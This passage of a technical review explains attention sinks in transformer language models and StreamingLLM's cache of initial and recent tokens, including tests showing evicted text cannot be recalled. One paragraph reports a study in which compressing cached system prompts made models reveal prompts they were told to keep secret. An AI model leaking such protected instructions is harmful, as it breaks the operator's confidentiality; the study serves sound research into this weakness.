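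The isolation has to happen in the early layers. Forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself in layers 1 to 3 produced 90 to 93 percent of the full effect, while doing so in middle or late layers produced almost none. This fits the mechanism in the previous section, in which early feed-forward blocks amplify a direction that an isolated token reliably reaches.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain what distinguishes an isolated token. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. Suppose that all value vectors have length one and that any two have an average cosine similarity of ρ. The output *o*<sub>i</sub> of a head with weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> then has an expected squared length of

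$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i\rVert^2 = \rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

The first token puts all its attention weight on itself, so if every value vector has length one, its output also has length one. If the cosine similarity between any two value vectors is 0.4, a token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens gets an output of length 0.64. Peng and colleagues measured a similar decline in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. Later parts of the model can use this difference in length to recognize the first token.

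When a text is longer than a model's attention window, later queries can't attend to the text's first token. Gu and colleagues found that the earliest token still in the window typically does not become a sink. This is because it has already mixed in information from the tokens before it.

### The requirement that weights sum to one

Isolation explains which token becomes the sink, but not why attention heads need one. Gu and colleagues tested the explanation that a sink absorbs a head's surplus attention. They gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and fixed its value vector at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73 percent of heads. The sink on the first token vanished, and the model predicted text as well as before. Adding a value vector without a key did not have this effect.

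They then gave the extra key a fixed value vector of varying length. The extra key was still the sink in 70 percent of heads at length 1, but in 44 percent at length 5 and under 2 percent at length 20, where the sink rate on the first token climbed back to 26 percent. Training thus moved attention away from a sink that would add substantially to a head's output. This is the most direct evidence that a sink is useful because attending to it adds almost nothing.

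In a larger model, an extra sink may not replace the first token so completely. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports a test of a learned sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It absorbed most of the unneeded attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The final design does not include the learned sink.

If sinks form because a head's attention weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between zero and one independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. They also trained a version that divides the sigmoid weights by their total, which restores the requirement. The last column is the average loss on unseen text, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

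| Attention weights | Model size | Sum to one | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60M | yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by total | 60M | yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | 60M | no | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax | 1B | yes | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1B | no | 2.5% | 3.10 |

For the models whose attention weights have no fixed total, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum only when measuring the sink. These models also had no massive activations.

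The two sigmoid versions with 60 million parameters differ only in the division, so normalization explains why one develops a sink and the other doesn't. Gu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that sinks stem "at least partially" from normalization. Their largest model had a billion parameters, and the result may not hold in a model a hundred times larger. Nguyen and colleagues report first-token concentration in Mamba that grows with depth. This would be evidence against normalization as the only cause, but it rests on the weak measurement described earlier.

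### How a sink turns a head down

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head's output has a simple form. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink as a gate. Write *a*<sub>i1</sub> for the weight that token *i* gives to the first token. The output is then approximately

$$o_i \approx (1-a_{i1})\sum_{j=2}^{i}\tilde a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where the weights ã<sub>ij</sub> are those the head would compute if the first token were absent. The factor in front scales the whole output. It is close to zero when the sink's score exceeds those of the other tokens by enough, and close to one when another token matches the query well.

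Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and 50 other tokens each have a score of 0. The other tokens together receive 0.25 of the attention, so the head contributes little. If one of them scores 7 instead, their share rises to 0.89, and the head copies mostly from that token. The sink's score stays at 5 and acts as a threshold that the rest of the text must exceed before the head has much effect.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that behaves this way in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise it attends to BOS. The value vector for BOS was the shortest of those plotted, and the one for the apostrophe was the longest. The head therefore makes a large update to a token that follows an apostrophe and leaves other tokens nearly unchanged.

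### The over-mixing account

An individual head has a sink because it sometimes has nothing to add. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also serve a purpose for the whole network. Attention averages information from different tokens, which makes their vectors more alike. In a simplified transformer with no residual connections or nonlinear steps, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Real models preserve these differences better, but Barbero and colleagues argue that depth and long texts still expose them to over-mixing, the loss of distinctions between tokens through too much averaging. Sinks would slow this mixing by keeping many heads nearly inactive.

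Their mathematical argument concerns how far a change to one token can spread. Let $v_i^{(0)}$ be the input vector of token *i* and $v_j^{(L)}$ the vector of token *j* after *L* layers. They prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L}\sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

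The left side measures how much token *j* changes when token *i* changes slightly. The right side sums over every route from *i* to *j*, with one step per layer. Each factor ā is the total weight that a layer's heads give to one step of the route, plus an extra term when a token keeps its own state through the residual connection. The constant *C* limits how much a single layer can magnify a change.

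The first token attends only to itself, so it can't pass on information from other tokens. Any attention the heads give to it therefore weakens the routes by which information travels between the other tokens. Suppose one token gives another a weight of 0.1. If a sink then takes 80 percent of the attention, that weight falls to 0.02, and the weight of a route with two such steps falls from 0.01 to 0.0004, a factor of 25. A sink at a later position would weaken these routes less, because it could still pass on information from the tokens before it.

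This is an upper limit on the spread, and the actual spread may be far below it, since *C* to the power of *L* can be enormous in a deep model. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can change them. The formula makes it plausible that sinks limit mixing, but confirming this requires measurement.

Barbero and colleagues tested how a one-word change to a prompt spreads through Gemma 7B with and without the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and measured how much every token's vector changed in each layer. The change stayed fairly contained with BOS, but without it the change spread much more strongly and the attention patterns became smoother. In another test, they asked the model to add increasingly long lists of numbers. The tokens' final vectors stayed further apart with BOS, and the gap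 between the two conditions grew with the length of the list.

These results agree with the account, but removing BOS is a crude way to remove a sink. If a model was trained with BOS at the start of every text, input without it is unlike the training data, and that alone could disorder the model's vectors. The experiments on BOS described below show how large such an effect can be.

### Context length and model size

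If sinks protect against over-mixing, they should be stronger in models trained on longer contexts, where each token can mix with more tokens. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with different context lengths on 5 billion tokens each. Almost no sinks formed at a context length of 128 tokens. The sink rate rose with context length and then leveled off. All the models predicted text about equally well.

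An experiment from the previous section is harder to explain by a need to limit mixing, at least without some further assumption. Sun and colleagues trained a model without ever requiring it to predict the first 1,024 tokens of a text. Every prediction it learned from had a long context, where over-mixing should be worst, yet it formed few sinks. The researchers conclude that the mix of context lengths in training is one of the main drivers of sinks.

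The account also implies that larger models should have stronger sinks, since a change can spread through more layers and heads. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average. It was 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model (80 layers) and 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model (126 layers).

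Three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. At the usual threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found clearly stronger sinks in larger models only in the Pythia family. Llama 2's sink rate was 92.5 percent at 7 billion parameters and 91.7 percent at 13 billion. But rates this high leave little room for growth, so the stricter threshold is better for comparing large models.

### How BOS is used in training

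Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length, so a chunk can begin mid-sentence. They may put BOS before each document, at the start of every chunk, or nowhere, and they may let tokens attend to the whole chunk or only to their own document. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens under several of these arrangements, then tested them with and without BOS.

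| Attention in training | BOS in training | First token in test | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk | never fixed in first place | ordinary | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Whole chunk | always first in chunk | BOS | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Whole chunk | always first in chunk | ordinary | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document | none | ordinary | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Own document | before each document | BOS | 83.3% | 2.67 |
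| Own document | before each document | ordinary | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Own document | always first in chunk | BOS | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Own document | always first in chunk | ordinary | 0.0% | 7.78 |

A model forms a sink whether or not it has seen BOS. But if BOS always comes first in training, the model relies on it completely. Without BOS, the model trained on whole chunks loses its sink, and its loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity of about 15 to about 1,900). Such a model presumably learns to recognize BOS itself and never has to learn to recognize the first position.

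The collapse shows that this trained model depends on its sink, but the rest of the table gives no evidence that a stronger sink makes a better model. Among the models whose tokens attend only to their own document, the loss is 2.67 at sink rates of both 28 and 91 percent.

Released models differ in the same way. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from Llama-3.1-8B, its sink rate fell only from 94 to 89 percent. The rate dropped only in the first two layers, after which the model formed the sink again on whatever token came first. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, removing BOS cut the rate from 87 to 2 percent. Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to the 16th position. In Llama-2-7B, both the first token and the displaced BOS were then strong sinks, while in Mistral the sink mostly moved with BOS.

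Mistral's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, when it no longer had a sink on the first token. This seriously challenges any claim that a softmax model needs a sink on its first token to predict text well. However, the texts were at most 64 tokens long, and the test does not rule out sinks on other tokens, such as periods. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral developed a different strategy because it was trained with a sliding window, which soon moves past the BOS token, but they leave a detailed study to future work.

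### A task that requires a sink

Experiments like these cannot show that a sink is unavoidable, because an untried training method might not produce one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one task every accurate softmax model must have a sink, however it was trained.

The input is a sequence of vectors that begins with BOS. One later token, at a random position, is the trigger, marked by a dedicated coordinate. All tokens except BOS also carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the vectors so far, excluding BOS, and at every other position it must output zero. This is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to various tokens in computer code but puts its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text.

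By the theorem, a model with a single attention layer and a small enough error gives BOS nearly all its attention at every position except the trigger. More exactly, for any small ε and δ there is an error level η such that every such model with error below η gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at all these positions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives ordinary tokens a fixed share of its attention, say 10 percent, at positions where the output must be zero. The tokens' content is random, so their contributions won't reliably cancel, and their value vectors must be close to zero. But at the trigger, the model computes the average from those same value vectors, so they must carry content and can't be close to zero. The attention must therefore go to BOS, whose value vector isn't needed for the average.

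The conflict disappears when attention weights aren't normalized. Ran-Milo constructs a model that solves the task exactly with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones. At non-trigger positions, all its attention weights are zero, including the weight on BOS. On sequences of 16 tokens, a trained softmax model put almost all its attention at these positions on BOS, while a trained ReLU model put almost none on BOS and was about as accurate.

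The proof extends to any form of attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. Sigmoid attention meets both conditions when its weights are divided by their total, and this is the form in which Gu and colleagues found sinks.

The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions, but the theorem doesn't determine which. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head with no sink and others with strong ones.

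The theorem gives little indication of how common sinks should be in ordinary text. It covers models made only of attention layers, without feed-forward parts or residual connections, and requires a tiny error even on the worst possible input. Its task also includes BOS, a token with no content. Predicting the next word never requires a head to output exactly zero, and a full transformer could cancel an unwanted output in a later layer. The theorem proves that a softmax head needs a sink if it must switch strictly between on and off. Measurements are needed to determine whether most heads in a large model must do this.

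### Rival readings

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes sinks as an unintended consequence of the causal mask, which makes the first token a natural anchor for attention. Lee also attributes sinks partly to the softmax and considers it unsettled whether they do harm. The experiments with isolated tokens confirm that the mask explains the sink's usual location. But the mask alone can't be enough to produce a sink, because Gu's sigmoid models have the same mask and form none. It also isn't necessary, since BERT has sinks without a causal mask.

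Peng and colleagues tried two ways of making sinks form sooner. One drops the requirement to predict a word from BOS, which frees that position to serve as a sink. The other reserves separate coordinates of the hidden state for the first position. Both produced better models than standard training, with gains comparable to those from gated attention, a design that gives heads a direct way to reduce their output. These results are consistent with the idea that models need an off switch for attention heads and benefit from getting it early. If sinks were only a side effect, there would be no reason to expect forming one sooner to help. But both changes affect more than the timing of the sink, so the improvement may have another source.

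Sun and colleagues instead think that sinks adjust the output of individual heads and bias some of them toward nearby words, which helps them capture local sentence structure. This view is compatible with the idea that sinks act as an off switch, since a head that attends to nearby words also needs a way to contribute little when none of them is relevant. Sun and colleagues also find that training can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, which is harder to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts.

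Another proposal is that sinks store global information that other tokens retrieve by attending to them. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found evidence for something similar in image models. In DINOv2, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so attending to them added little, as an off switch requires. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them. Attention weights alone do not distinguish the two groups.

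Fesser and colleagues then set the sinks' value vectors to zero. This made little difference for the first group but substantially changed the model's final representations for the second. Replacing a sink's value vector with one from a sink in another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector. The second group therefore matters to the computation, but in the heads tested, most of what it passes on is the same for every image rather than a summary of the particular image.

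In a language model with a causal mask, the first token cannot store a summary of the text because it cannot attend to any other token. It can pass on only its own identity and a constant signal. Later sinks do not have this restriction. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release" in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. A sink after the first token catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds a shared component to their vectors, and this tag remains visible in deeper layers. In the paper's example, one head has two sinks, and the tokens cluster according to which sink they attended to. The paper presents this mechanism as an addition to the explanations of the first-token sink. Its evidence comes from a single prompt, so it does not show how often later sinks carry this kind of information.

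## Streaming with a few initial tokens and a recent window

Chat assistants and live transcription services keep adding text, and with full attention the KV cache grows with every token. Window attention keeps memory constant by caching only the most recent tokens, but in 2023 Xiao and colleagues found that some models fail as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. Their method, StreamingLLM, prevents this by also keeping the first four tokens. A model can then generate text indefinitely, but it cannot use tokens that have left the cache.

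### Why window attention fails

Evicting a token changes neither the current query nor the other tokens' keys, so the exponentials of their scores stay the same. Only one term drops out of the softmax denominator. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the consequences for a single eviction. If a head gave token *j* the weight *a*<sub>j</sub>, the weight on every other token *i* becomes

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i}{1-a_j}$$

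The head's output *o* then changes to

$$\tilde o = \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1-a_j}$$

where *v*<sub>j</sub> is the value vector of the evicted token. If *a*<sub>j</sub> is 0.001, as for many ordinary tokens, the other weights rise by a tenth of a percent.

A sink has a large attention weight and a value vector close to zero. Evicting it barely changes the output's direction but multiplies the output's length by 1/(1 − *a*<sub>j</sub>). The output doubles if the sink had half of the attention, and grows a hundredfold if it had 99 percent. The heads that change most are therefore those that added almost nothing to the residual stream because most of their attention went to the sink, and after eviction they add a full-sized output.

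Weights of this size are common even in long texts. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the 4,096th token's attention goes to the first token in Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 texts. The share was often more than half in layers above the bottom two.

The damage also spreads from layer to layer, because each layer has lost its own sink and receives hidden states that the layers below have distorted. It then spreads to later tokens, which attend to the new token's distorted keys and values in the cache. Gu and colleagues found that the oldest remaining token usually can't take over as the sink.

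### The effect of keeping four tokens

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book from PG-19, a collection of long books, and compared several ways of handling the cache.

| Tokens the model can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All past tokens | 5,641 |
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| Recent tokens only, recomputed at every step | 5.43 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
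| 4 line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

When the model keeps only recent tokens, its predictions are nearly useless. Replacing the four oldest tokens in the window with the first four of the book restores normal predictions. Full attention also fails, but because the book is far longer than the 4,096-token sequences Llama 2 was trained on.

Replacing the book's four opening tokens with line breaks raises perplexity by only 4 percent, so the tokens' content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the tokens' position rather than their meaning.

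A line break isn't an entirely neutral replacement, since newlines can become sinks elsewhere in a text. But Sun and colleagues also found in their vocabulary test that almost any token can act as a sink at the first position. "Position" here means the circumstances in which the model computed the token. The first token's cached key and value still reflect that the model computed it with no tokens before it, however long the text becomes.

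### How StreamingLLM works

StreamingLLM needs no further training. It divides the cache into a fixed part for the first four tokens and a rolling part for recent ones. For each new token it proceeds as follows:

1. If the cache is full, evict the oldest token in the rolling part.
2. Number the cached tokens consecutively from zero, ignoring any gap that eviction has left, and give the new token the next number.
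3. Apply the position encoding for these numbers, let the new token attend to the cached tokens and itself, and predict the next token.
4. Add the new token's key and value to the rolling part.

The paper's example has a cache of seven tokens, four fixed and three rolling. Xiao and colleagues also show in their slides how the cache's contents change. Tokens are numbered from zero.

| New token | Tokens in the cache | Evicted so far | Positions used |
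|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0–6 | none | 0–7 |
| 8 | 0–3, 5–7 | 4 | 0–7 |
| 9 | 0–3, 6–8 | 4, 5 | 0–7 |

When the model processes token 9, tokens 6, 7 and 8 get positions 4, 5 and 6, and token 9 gets position 7. Tokens 3 and 6 now have adjacent positions, although two tokens separated them in the original text.

Renumbering keeps every distance within the size of the cache. Without it, the distance to the first four tokens would keep growing with the stream. After a million tokens, the model would have to handle a distance of a million positions, far longer than any it was trained on.

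In a model with rotary encoding, StreamingLLM stores each key before rotation and rotates it at every step to match its current place in the cache. In a model with ALiBi, it computes the distance penalty from the cache positions. The method doesn't suit a model like GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token before the first layer, because the cached keys and values already include that position.

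Renumbering is unnecessary while the text stays within the length a model was trained on. *KV-Fold* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of cache on Llama-3.1-8B with the original positions, and the model's predictions stayed stable over texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the longest it supports.

### Recomputing the window

Discarding the cache at every step and recomputing the recent tokens also avoids the failure. The oldest token in the window then has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself and can become a new sink. This probably explains why recomputation reaches a perplexity of 5.43 without any tokens from the start of the book.

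Recomputation is slow because it compares all pairs of tokens in the window for each new token. With a window of *L* tokens, the computation per new token grows with *L*². StreamingLLM compares only the new token with the cached ones, so its computation grows with *L*. On an Nvidia A6000 processor, Xiao and colleagues found recomputation up to 22.2 times slower per token for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, with similar memory use.

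### How many initial tokens a model needs

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial tokens while keeping the total cache size fixed at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models. They measured perplexity over 400,000 tokens of PG-19.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
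| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Window attention harms all four models. Falcon and Pythia get noticeably worse, while Llama 2 becomes useless. The usual advice to keep four initial tokens comes from Llama 2, since the other three models recover fully with one.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model spreads its sink over several tokens when its training texts don't all begin with the same token. Llama 2's developers put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into chunks, so a chunk usually began with an arbitrary token. This explanation doesn't account for why the other models need only one token, since Xiao and colleagues say those models also lacked a consistent starting token.

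### Training with a sink token or a zero sink

If an inconsistent first token is the problem, a model trained with the same extra token at the start of every text should need only that one initial token. Xiao and colleagues tested this with models of 160 million parameters, trained for 143,000 steps. One had ordinary attention. For another, every training text began with a learnable sink token, a placeholder whose vector the model adjusts during training.

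A further model used Miller's proposed correction to the softmax, which adds one to the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

If all four visible tokens score −5, each gets a weight of 0.0066 instead of 0.25, so the head can add almost nothing. The extra one in the denominator is what an invisible token would contribute if its key and value were all zeros, since its score would be zero and *e*<sup>0</sup> is one. Xiao and colleagues therefore call this a zero sink.

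The table gives perplexity on one book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The learnable sink tokens count as initial tokens, but the zero sink doesn't, since it is part of the formula and eviction can't remove it.

| Trained with | 0 initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
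| Two learnable sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

As predicted, the model with one learnable sink token needs only that initial token. It trained much like the ordinary model and did about as well on seven standard benchmarks. But it depends on its sink far more. Without initial tokens, its perplexity is 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model. A model with two learnable sink tokens comes to need both. Barbero and colleagues saw the same dependence in models whose training texts always began with a beginning-of-sequence token.

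The zero sink should make other sinks unnecessary, yet the model that has it collapses more completely than any other when its first tokens leave the cache. This is probably because the zero sink's score is fixed at zero. To put most of its weight there, a head has to push the scores of all real tokens well below zero, and it may be easier to learn a high score for the first token instead. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a learnable extra key in each head did replace the sink on the first token, which supports this explanation.

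These are single runs of small models tested on one book, so only the large differences are meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, take an intermediate approach by adding a learned number to the softmax denominator in each attention head. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* notes that this number is the same for every query, whereas the score from a sink token's key can vary by query.

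### What leaves the cache

Suppose a model has processed 10,000 tokens with a cache for 4 initial and 1,020 recent tokens. The cache holds tokens 1 to 4 and 8,981 to 10,000. The model has discarded tokens 5 to 8,980, almost nine tenths of the text.

The evicted tokens include most of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If the prompt is 300 tokens long, only its first four tokens remain, and these may be just formatting markers. The developer can pin the whole prompt, exempting it from eviction, but a cache of the same size then has room for 724 recent tokens instead of 1,020.

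*MemDecay* (2026) measured this loss in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After conversations of roughly 400 to 1,700 tokens, the models answered 24 questions about the system prompt. When the cache kept only four initial tokens and the most recent ones, they got at most 2 right in any setting. With the system prompt pinned and half of all tokens kept, they got 24 right after short conversations and 21 after long ones, the same as with a full cache. Pinning protected only the system prompt. In the short conversations, all 24 facts from the user's opening message were lost.

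When only part of a prompt is evicted, the order of its instructions affects which ones the model follows. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) shortened the cached system prompts of Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with StreamingLLM and four other methods. Each prompt contained a task instruction and a secrecy instruction not to reveal the prompt. When the secrecy instruction came first, the models still followed the task instruction well but revealed the prompt more often as more of it was evicted. At the highest compression they revealed less again, because too little of the text was left to repeat. When the task instruction came first, the models soon began to neglect it instead.

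StreamingLLM's own results on long documents show the same loss. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on six tasks from the LongBench test suite, giving it either 1,750 tokens from each end of the input or StreamingLLM's 4 initial and 3,496 recent tokens. The model scored lower with StreamingLLM on all six tasks. It scored 11.6 instead of 18.7 on questions about long stories, but only 0.3 points lower on news summaries. When StreamingLLM kept 1,750 initial tokens instead of 4, the scores returned to about the level reached with tokens from both ends.

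The beginning of a text can therefore matter in two unrelated ways. Its first few tokens keep attention stable regardless of their content, and four line breaks can work as well. The rest of the beginning matters for its content, which no sink can replace. StreamingLLM keeps the tokens that receive the most attention and discards the rest of the beginning before any other part of the text. So a model can give most of its attention to the start of a text and still be unable to answer a question about it.

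### Why stable perplexity is not memory

Xiao and colleagues joined the 100 books of the PG-19 test set into one stream and ran models from the Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and Pythia families over more than 4 million tokens of it. Perplexity stayed stable except for fluctuations at the transitions between books.

This stable perplexity is strong evidence that the model keeps working, but it doesn't show whether the model remembers earlier text. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the model can read the same amount of text after 4 million tokens as after 5,000. Its task is equally hard at both points, so its perplexity should be about the same even if it has forgotten everything outside the cache.

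Perplexity also changes little with the amount of text the model can read. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.73 with 508 recent tokens, 9.08 with 2,044 and 9.59 with 4,092. MPT-7B got slightly worse with every increase. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't make full use of a longer context. Most words in a book are also easy enough to predict from the preceding page or so. When four times as many recent tokens lower perplexity by just 7 percent, a flat perplexity curve isn't evidence that a model uses any older text.

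*Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a model can predict stably over any length without remembering anything beyond its window. In the proof, each token in a stream depends only on the *W* tokens before it, so a model that keeps exactly *W* tokens can predict the stream perfectly forever. If someone then asks for a random symbol that appeared *W* + 1 tokens ago, nothing in the model's memory depends on that symbol, so the model can only guess.

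### Why StreamEval misses the loss

Xiao and colleagues also tested question answering. They joined thousands of multiple-choice science questions into one stream and had chat versions of Llama 2 answer each in turn. On the easier of two question sets, the 70-billion-parameter model got 91.4 percent right with StreamingLLM, 91.3 percent when it saw each question separately and 0.1 percent with window attention. Each question contained all the information the model needed, so the test did not require it to remember earlier parts of the stream.

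StreamEval is a test closer to real use. The model reads a stream of lines that each state a fact, and after every ten new lines it gets a question whose answer is always 20 lines back. With StreamingLLM, accuracy held up reasonably well even as the input approached 120,000 tokens.

Each line in StreamEval has 23 tokens, and each question is about a line 20 lines earlier, so the answer is always about 460 tokens back, well inside the cache. The model can still read it however long the stream gets. StreamEval can therefore show that a model has broken down, but it doesn't test whether the model can recall older text.

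In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues varied the distance. They used a version of Llama-2-7B adapted for contexts of 32,000 tokens and asked 10,000 questions at each distance.

| Distance to the answer, in tokens | 2,044 recent tokens | 4,092 | 8,188 | 16,380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80% | 84.60% | 81.15% | 77.65% |
| 1,840 | 75.30% | 77.15% | 76.40% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 | 0.00% | 61.60% | 50.10% | 40.50% |
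| 4,600 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 62.75% | 46.90% |
| 9,200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.70% |
| 13,800 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 28.50% |
| 18,400 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Accuracy falls to zero as soon as the answer lies outside the cache. A larger cache moves this limit further back but lowers accuracy at the shortest distance, from 86 to 78 percent. In this test, then, the model can find a fact only if it is in the cache, and even then it sometimes fails. Xiao and colleagues say that their method does not extend a model's context and is unsuitable for summarizing long documents or answering questions about them.

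### Later tests of recall

Newer work confirms the limit. Nadali and colleagues hid a sentence with a five-digit number in texts of 128,000 tokens and, at the end of each text, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the number. When the model kept only 4 initial and 1,020 recent tokens, it gave the right number in all three trials with the sentence just before the question. It failed in all nine trials at the three greater distances, the nearest about 8,000 tokens. Nine trials are few, but a model would almost never guess a five-digit number correctly.

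Nadali and colleagues' method, which keeps the whole cache and processes the text in pieces, retrieved the number at 8,000 tokens and usually at the greatest distance. Its cache needed 17 GB, compared with 0.13 GB for StreamingLLM, and it took 166 seconds rather than 22. The perplexities were much closer, at about 11.7 for the full cache and 14.3 for StreamingLLM.

Cao and colleagues compared more alternatives, using a cache of 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity at 128,000 tokens relative to its value at 2,000, and recall of a fact from about 16,000 tokens back. The recall test had four possible answers, so guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time.

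| Method | Relative perplexity | Relative time per token | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window attention | 5.40 | 1.00 | 25% |
| StreamingLLM | 1.04 | 1.03 | 25% |
| Recomputed window | 1.02 | 7.80 | 25% |
| Learned memory of fixed size | 1.08 | 1.12 | 46% |
| StreamingLLM with an external store | 1.05 | 1.35 | 78% |
| Full cache | 1.00 | 38.0 | 96% |

StreamingLLM fixes the perplexity of window attention but doesn't improve its recall. When Cao and colleagues increased the number of initial tokens kept from zero to eight, relative perplexity fell from 5.40 to 1.03, but recall of facts from about 4,000 tokens back stayed at 25 or 26 percent. Doubling the cache raised recall to 91 percent. The exact figures are hard to check because they describe their model only as a pretrained causal decoder, but the pattern agrees with the two tests on Llama models.

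### Traces of evicted tokens

The cached keys and values of recent tokens can still hold information copied from evicted tokens, and later tokens can copy it again. Cao and colleagues' claim that an evicted token has no remaining path to the output is therefore too strong.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models can use such traces. They placed a secret code near the start of a prompt, followed by filler text and a four-option question about the code. The cache held only the 512 most recent tokens, with no initial tokens pinned. As a control, they recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, which removes all traces. Accuracy in the control was close to chance once the code was outside those 512 tokens.

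The table gives accuracy with the rolling cache after the model had lost direct access to the code. Distances are measured back from the first of the last 512 tokens.

| Model | Code 2 tokens outside | Code 10 tokens outside |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

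In some models, traces can evidently be enough to answer a question. In a harder version, the code lay 32 to 256 tokens outside the window, and an earlier sentence explained how to recognize it. When fewer than 512 tokens separated that sentence from the code, Meta's Muse Glimmer averaged 95 percent and Mistral 54 percent. At 512 tokens or more, their averages fell to 63 and 40 percent, and the other three models were close to chance.

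Mistral and Muse Glimmer both have layers designed for a limited window, so training may have taught them to pass information along. But the models also differ in size, data and much else, and DeLise and Cromelin don't claim to have isolated the cause. The missing sink may also have hurt the other models. None of the caches kept the first tokens, so some of the failures over long gaps may come from window attention breaking down rather than from a lack of traces. Repeating the test with the first four tokens kept in the cache would separate these two explanations.

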